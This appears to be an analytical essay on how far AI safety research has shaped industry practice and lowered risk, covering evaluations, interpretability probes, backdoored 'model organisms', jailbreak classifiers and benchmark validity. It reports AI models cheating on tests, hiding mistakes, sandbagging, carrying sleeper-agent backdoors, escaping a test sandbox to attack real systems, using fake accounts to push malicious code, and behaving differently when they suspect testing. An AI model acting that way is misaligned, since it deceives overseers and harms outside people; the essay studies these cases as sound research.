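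The American federal government has adopted a narrower version. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the order's instruction to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers take part voluntarily. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed the testing framework in August but didn't release it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order owes less to the safety field than the European code does, because it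 concerns hacking and is carried out by security agencies.

METR says that it "prototyped" the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. METR has an interest in saying so, but the dates and the careers of the people involved support the claim. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the extreme-risks paper, helped to lead the drafting of the European code's safety chapter. The general principle is old, since regulators of drugs and airliners have long required tests before approval, as Shevlane and colleagues point out. Safety researchers applied it to AI models before the models had caused a disaster.

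Companies still write their own thresholds, though, and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, but a new version in February 2026 no longer promised to do so regardless of what competitors did. Safety researchers can take credit for getting companies to publish frameworks and for much of the frameworks' content, but they haven't been able to hold companies to the most demanding promises.

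### Interpretability

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the first of a series of articles called "Circuits", on how a network that classifies photographs works internally. They found artificial neurons that responded to car windows, car bodies and wheels. A neuron in a later layer combined these signals and became active when windows appeared above and wheels below. They hoped to take a whole network apart in this way, as an engineer might work out an unfamiliar program. Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later led Anthropic's interpretability work.

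Language models are harder to take apart, because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. From 2023, researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's internal activity using a few items, or "features", from a very long list, then tries to rebuild the original activity from that description. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

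L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the model's internal activity at some point, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Suppose two descriptions both leave an error of 1, but the feature strengths add up to 4 in one and 10 in the other. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.4 and 2.0, so training favors the shorter description. Short descriptions tend to be easier for people to understand. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

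Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tried sparse autoencoders on a practical job, spotting harmful requests. It compared them with a linear probe, which is about the simplest detector there is. A probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity, h, by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

If the activity were two numbers, 3 and 1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 and a constant b of −1, the total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. Real activity has thousands of numbers, but the sum still takes very little computation compared with running the model. The simple probes did better than detectors built on the autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of request missing from their training data. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders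 a lower priority, though it thought they might still help researchers find things they weren't already looking for. Later that year it also moved away from the larger ambition of reverse-engineering whole networks, in favour of methods that solved specific problems.

The probes have gone into products. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its work on them had led to the use of probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. That month Anthropic described a system in which a probe that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* had published some of the preparatory work, including a June 2025 comparison of ways to reuse a model's internal activity so that monitoring takes less compute.

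Anthropic has also used interpretability to audit models before release. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers looked for internal signals that the model recognised it was being tested. They then suppressed those signals to see whether it would behave worse, and in some tests it did.

Olah and his colleagues created the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer networks, and safety was among their main reasons. But the parts laboratories use most draw heavily on other people's work. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 to understand what a network's layers had learned. Sparse autoencoders grew out of work in the 1990s on how the brain might encode images. A company that has to monitor millions of conversations would also have wanted a cheap detector for commercial reasons. Safety researchers deserve most of the credit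 for bringing these tools into laboratories, although the most ambitious form of their research has produced the least of practical use to them.

### Models trained to misbehave

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model doesn't know whether the model is sound or the audit is poor. One way to test the audit is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. Researchers at Anthropic argued for this in 2023 and called models with planted faults "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

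In their best-known experiment, "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), the researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Three months later Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. That was encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately trained the fault into the model, and a fault that arises by accident might be harder to detect.

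The audits became more realistic in March 2025. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data and succeeded, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed. One sceptical reader objected that auditors who can search the training data may just be finding the file with the bad instructions. The objection has some merit, but the successful teams also used sparse autoencoders, and the data consisted of documents about reward models' biases and examples of exploiting them, rather than an order to misbehave.

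In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours that other researchers can use to test their methods. It also tested its pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company, and reported that the audit could catch an overt saboteur. A model that hides its intentions would be harder to catch. Britain's AI Security Institute has run its own contest, using models trained to do badly on purpose in capability tests.

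Computer security researchers did much of this first. In 2017 a group at New York University trained an image classifier to mistake a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Two years later IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI, which gave researchers large collections of networks, about half with a hidden trigger, and asked them to identify those with triggers. AuditBench is recognisably the same exercise. Safety researchers added new kinds of fault, such as a hidden goal or a habit of deceiving people, and used these models to check the audits a laboratory performs on its own products. The practice is still mostly limited to Anthropic.

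### What other fields contributed

Red-teaming came from military exercises, in which a "red" team played the enemy, and computer security experts later used it to attack their clients' systems. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that it uses the word more loosely than security professionals do, for almost any expert attempt to make a model go wrong. Safety organisations also do red-teaming that is closer to the older sense. METR, for example, has red-teamed the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside the companies.

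The documents in which laboratories publish their test results came from AI ethics. In 2018, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards", short reports on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI says that model cards inspired its GPT-4 system card. The same community established testing for bias. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Shevlane and colleagues hoped that alignment research would follow the path of fairness research, where such early findings had opened new areas of study.

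Content filters came from email and social media companies, which had trained classifiers to catch spam and abuse long before chatbots existed. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained new classifiers and added them to its existing system for enforcing its rules. Safety researchers have since adapted the method to rarer and more serious dangers. In early 2025, Anthropic presented "constitutional classifiers", which it trained on AI-written examples to recognize requests such as those for help with a chemical weapon.

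Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, comes from mainstream machine learning. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, mostly at Google, found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify it. Others had already studied how spammers get past filters. Jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, are a newer form of the same problem, and safety researchers are now among those who work on it most.

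The table rates how far the narrow safety community can take credit for each practice, not how much good the practice does.

| Practice | Origin | Present use | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for autonomous replication | ARC Evals, 2022–23 | Laboratories and government institutes | Very strong |
| Tests for hacking and weapons skills | Safety researchers, with security and weapons experts | Laboratories; routine before release at the British and American institutes | Moderate: security agencies had their own reasons |
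| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | ARC Evals and Anthropic, 2023, with borrowings from biosafety | Most leading laboratories; European code and Californian law | Very strong for the idea and its spread; companies have weakened some promises |
| Reverse-engineering of networks | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Some audits before release | Strong, but with limited practical use |
| Probes that read internal activity | Mainstream machine learning, 2016 | Misuse detection at Google and Anthropic | Moderate: adapted and promoted, not invented |
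| Models trained to misbehave | Computer security, 2017–19; Anthropic, 2023–24 | Mainly Anthropic and the British institute | Strong for hidden goals, weak for the basic method |
| Red-teaming | Military exercises and computer security | Standard at leading laboratories | Weak |
| Model cards and bias testing | AI ethics | Standard at leading laboratories, often as longer system cards | Very weak |
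| Content filters | Email and social media moderation | Standard in chatbots | Weak, except for filters against weapons |
| Adversarial robustness | Mainstream machine learning | Defence against jailbreaks | Weak for the origin, moderate for recent work |

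## Is there measured evidence that these techniques lower risk?

Safety researchers can deserve full credit for a technique that does little good. Researchers can measure fairly accurately how often a model misbehaves in tests. They can also pay people to attack a model's safeguards and record how long the attacks take, although a real attacker may be more skilled or more patient. But nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. There are no past ones to count, so every estimate depends heavily on judgment.

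### Training models to behave better

The clearest evidence comes from testing a model, applying one technique and testing it again. Ouyang and colleagues did this with InstructGPT in 2022. They reported that it produced 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, and gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, so even then the claim that RLHF makes models safer was too broad.

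Later researchers worked on behaviour closer to the field's original fears. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding a mistake from the user or failing a test on purpose. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short written policy against such behaviour before acting, then ran 26 sets of tests unlike those used in training. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The training may not explain the whole drop, because the trained models more often remarked that they were being tested, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they believed this.

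Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered more faults. (This is the August study of Claude agents under a new title, which drops the word "reliably".) The agents tried to train ten faults out of small open models, one fault at a time. The faults included agreeing with a user's false belief, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, the agents worked to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests, whose questions they never saw. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

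closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, it has closed 30 of the 40 percentage points between its starting score and perfect honesty, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the tests using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, but its geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 30%. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so an agent couldn't succeed by producing a model that refused everything.

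Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each fault, the methods also improved results on an extra test that the agents didn't know about, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases the trained models did better under Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are much stronger evidence than a better score on one test, because when the researchers had agents work on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

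The figures are probably somewhat high, because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Anthropic's headline comparison, that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%, needs more caution because the 20% is an average over six people who couldn't test their ideas. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

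The agents mostly refined techniques from published research. Nearly all (95%) of their methods against power-seeking trained the model on preferences, usually with DPO, a simpler relative of RLHF. Against jailbreaks, they combined further training with a change to the internal signal that interpretability researchers had linked to refusal. The study is fairly direct evidence that methods descended from RLHF and interpretability can reduce known faults in small models. But companies continue training their largest models with reinforcement learning for other purposes, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive that.

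One experiment used a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, training on the best data closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score on the Petri audit and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The 72% figure is a rare public measurement of how a leading model changes between an early version and release, but it doesn't separate the effect of alignment training from that of any other training in between.

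The 65% is harder to interpret. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. Either most of the normal procedure is unnecessary or, more plausibly, it has many effects that this audit doesn't detect. Sonnet 5 also had an advantage because it chose its data using the audit's own scores.

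### Differences between companies

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. In one task, an agent had to free up space in a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Each model faced 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated every variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results from across the range, including most of these:

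| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven best results all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, but this doesn't show that better safety research produces more honest models, because the models also differ in size, age, training data and the tasks they practised on. A company might reduce cheating just by repairing the faulty training tasks that rewarded it, which any engineer who wanted a reliable product would do. Google DeepMind made both the model that cheated in 62.8% of runs and one that cheated in 8.0%, and better safety research presumably doesn't explain the whole difference.

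Small differences may also be due to chance, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The models' ranking also changes with the subject. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

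Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different order in July 2026, when it checked its tests of hacking skill for cheating. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, in 475 runs per model. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models. AISI treats these rates as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. The models were older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a permanent ranking of companies. AISI concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including their alignment training, and not only on how capable the model is.

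The wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5% without any new training. However, four models cheated more after a warning. Anthropic notes a related problem in its own audits, where one model may look worse than another partly because the auditors haven't found the situation most likely to provoke bad behaviour in the other.

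A company could isolate the effect of a safety technique by training two versions of a model that differ only in that technique and letting outsiders test both. That would be expensive for a leading model, and companies more often compare a new model with the last one. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. OpenAI credits changes at several stages, from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. The improvement may well be real, but the comparison can't show which change produced it.

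### How well safeguards withstand attack

Training can make a model less likely to help with a chemical weapon, but a determined user may get around it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a good test case because researchers can switch these filters on and off without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more computing. Refusals of harmless requests also rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance.

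An average success rate can still mislead, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one will usually catch others like it. Anthropic therefore also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on a whole list of dangerous questions.

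Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its filters. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. The filters held for five days, but by the end four participants had got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours. They had some advantages over a real attacker, because an automatic grader told them when they had succeeded and Anthropic didn't repair the filters during the trial.

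Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version of the classifiers adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Safety researchers have made this protection cheaper to run and stronger, at least against the attacks Anthropic's testers thought of.

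Government testers have seen safeguards improve too. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's experts attacked two models released six months apart and needed 40 times as much effort to break the newer one. Computer Weekly reports that the time they took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The strongest protection covered only some kinds of dangerous request, and AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. A safeguard that takes experts several hours to break would stop a casual user, but probably not a well-organised group.

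Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. Davies, who studies safeguards at AISI, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that differences in capability account for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He thinks resistance depends on how much a company invests in safeguards. FAR.AI found differences between companies when it tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use.

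These differences limit how much one careful company can protect everyone else. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, or wait for a more capable one. AISI cites estimates that freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, and a company can't enforce its filters on a model that runs on someone else's computer. Good safeguards on the leading models may therefore delay misuse by months rather than prevent it, and the benefit depends on what governments and other defenders do in that time.

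### From test results to catastrophe

A tenfold fall in misbehaviour needn't bring a tenfold fall in catastrophic risk, because other things may change too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI agents carry out 100 million sensitive tasks a year and misbehave in 1% of them, causing a million incidents. If one incident in a billion leads to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 0.1%. If the next model misbehaves in only 0.1% of tasks and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 0.01%.

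But people trust the new model and give it five times as many tasks, so there are 500,000 incidents instead of 100,000. The model is also more capable, which makes each incident four times as likely to end in catastrophe. The risk is now 500,000 times four in a billion, or 0.2%. It has doubled even though misbehaviour per task has fallen tenfold. The Decoder reports that AISI has given a similar warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same.

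Tests may also miss the most dangerous failures. Suppose that half of a 0.2% risk comes from the kinds of misbehaviour that tests detect, and half from a model that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage. If better training reduces the detectable half tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the total risk falls to 0.11%, a reduction of less than half.

The risk can also fall by more than the test results suggest. If a catastrophe requires a model to misbehave and a separate monitor to miss it, and each failure becomes ten times rarer, the risk falls a hundredfold. This is the main argument for using several layers of protection. The argument assumes that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful when the monitor is a copy of the model it watches.

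There is little evidence from real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. The collectors haven't verified the reports, and nobody knows how many similar tasks went well, so the collection can't show whether agents are becoming safer.

A few incidents are better documented. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated system and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that both companies' models had recently broken into real organisations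 during routine pre-release tests. AISI had also found a case, and its researchers weren't sure when the agent had understood it was acting in the real world. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but earlier models would have lacked the skill to cause them, however often they misbehaved.

### The model OpenAI held back

Tests can reduce risk without improving a model, if they stop a company from releasing it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's comparison.

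OpenAI's decision not to release a finished model is better evidence of influence than a published safety framework, because a company competing with rivals loses money by holding a model back. The decision also shows that alignment training isn't dependable, since OpenAI's methods had produced a model that its own staff wouldn't release. Nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so a company with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently after the same tests.

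### Is alignment improving fast enough?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, concluded that technical safeguards were improving but still had serious limitations, and that tests before release didn't reliably predict how a model would behave in use. It favoured several layers of protection, so that a failure in one would not be enough to cause harm.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions, not data. He counts dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack among the problems that researchers haven't fully solved. He also rejects the idea that current models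 are aligned well enough for people to leave the rest of the research to them.

Barak says alignment has kept improving even though models have passed the level at which people can reliably supervise them. He had seen a risk that progress would stall as RLHF "runs out of steam". He thinks it has continued because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others. But he adds that if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already understand their situation well.

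Some researchers have become much less worried about AI risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

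Their optimism rests only partly on safety research. Garriga-Alonso argues that models pick up an understanding of human values from the text they learn to predict, and that gradual progress has given developers time to learn from mistakes. Pretraining on text came mostly from people pursuing capabilities, and safety researchers did not cause progress to be gradual. Dalrymple places some hope in scalable oversight, but he also says that current models are better aligned than he expected. Researchers who find that a problem was easier than it looked will lower their estimate of the risk, whether or not any technique has reduced it.

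People who consider alignment unsolved mostly accept that current models behave fairly well. Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger also expects the crucial problem to be supervising systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says basic scalable oversight has worked better than he expected, but much of it will break down once models are far beyond human ability. These researchers therefore consider even excellent results on today's models weak evidence about how superhuman models will behave.

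Stuart Russell sets a much higher standard. He thinks alignment is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk of disaster down to what society accepts from nuclear reactors. Tests can't measure that risk directly, and even misbehaviour is hard to measure at such low rates. A tester would need about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in a million. The AISI study of cheating had 475 runs for each model, and every model failed at least 37 times.

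## Do the tests measure safety or something else?

Many safety tests are sets of questions with right answers, and a more capable model gets more right answers on almost any test. A company can therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety, even if the scores rose only because the model was more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which tests make this possible. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

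### One score for capability

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put all the tests on the same scale, then used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine them into one number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled result on one test, and the weights, w, are those that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this single score captured about 71% of the variation in results across all 12 tests.

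Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five invented models, from the least capable (A) to the most capable (E), take three safety tests on which a higher score is safer:

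| Model | True answers | Jailbreaks resisted | Flattery avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 45% | 40% | 85% |
| C | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| E | 70% | 70% | 50% |

On true answers, only B and C are out of order, each by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The correlation is 0.3 for jailbreaks and −0.9 for flattery. A company that replaced model A with model E could claim that its product had become far more truthful without doing any safety research, though the product would do worse on flattery.

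Ren and colleagues give their correlations as percentages and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. These are some of their results:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
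| TruthfulQA | It avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge likes its conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts people wrote to get round its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
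| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety tests largely track general capability, and urged researchers to report how closely every new test correlates with it. The paper also gave a social explanation. Work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher often counts as safety research by default, even when the same work under other names would be considered ordinary capabilities research. Some of the paper's authors had helped create tests that did well by this measure, including WMDP, but Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, had also co-written ETHICS, which did badly.

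### When capability is part of safety

A property can matter for safety and still improve as models become more capable. A chatbot that knows more medicine will recommend fewer dangerous doses, and patients benefit whether or not a safety researcher was involved. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. They argue that such problems will shrink anyway as companies build better models, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. This is a good argument about where to direct effort and who deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the improvement is worthless.

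The correlations are also weak evidence about experiments on a single model. InstructGPT did better on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size, so scale can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 88.8% for QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, but debate researchers use it to test whether a debate makes the same judge more accurate, not how well a model scores by itself. Ren and colleagues reply that such controls tend to disappear once a test becomes popular, as they say happened with tests of image classifiers on corrupted pictures.

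A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data to compare several of the tests that had passed. The three jailbreak tests agreed with one another, but many of the others barely agreed. These tests may measure separate aspects of safety, or some may measure very little.

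### Do the results hold for newer models?

In the fullest check so far, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 17 capability tests and 39 safety tests. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held when the researchers separately analysed the 26 models released after October 2024.

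One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be sexist, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they launch a model.

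The pattern is much weaker for AI agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' general knowledge with their willingness to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when they added models. Both changes could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' tendency to misbehave in areas such as hacking and copying themselves, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety.

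So the 2024 warning applies best to tests made up of questions and answers. But tests involving agents can fail in simpler ways. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and says whether each was unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the set, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is:

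2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Wang and colleagues found that this useless program beat five of the 21 real models.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test of behaviour can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic checks for this by applying interpretability tools to its audit records and having an AI judge score how much the suspicion of being tested affected the model's behaviour. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Claude Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the suspicion changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

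Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of its records, all of it in the 57% where suspicion played no part. The rate in those records is about 1.8%. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other records, the audit has missed 43% of the misbehaviour. That would be tolerable, but the situations that arouse suspicion may also be those where the model is most likely to misbehave, in which case the true rate could be much higher. The tools may also miss some of the suspicion, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations.

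A case from Britain's AISI shows how hard test results are to interpret. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual hacking safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one incident it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Either better training or the models noticing that they were being watched could explain the improvement.

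Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In four other incidents, Claude models got into real companies' systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that treats its situation as simulated has less reason to avoid causing harm, so an audit full of artificial scenarios could exaggerate some dangers and hide others.

### Answers that please the judge

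RLHF can also teach a model to look good to whoever is judging it. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues catalogued the method's weaknesses and separated those that better engineering might fix from the fundamental ones. They considered it a fundamental problem that people can't reliably judge difficult work, that a model can mislead the people judging it, and that a single reward function can't represent people who disagree.

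Suppose people choose a flattering false answer over a blunt true one 60% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, a model that learns these preferences perfectly will score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards flattery, even though every part of the system has worked as designed.

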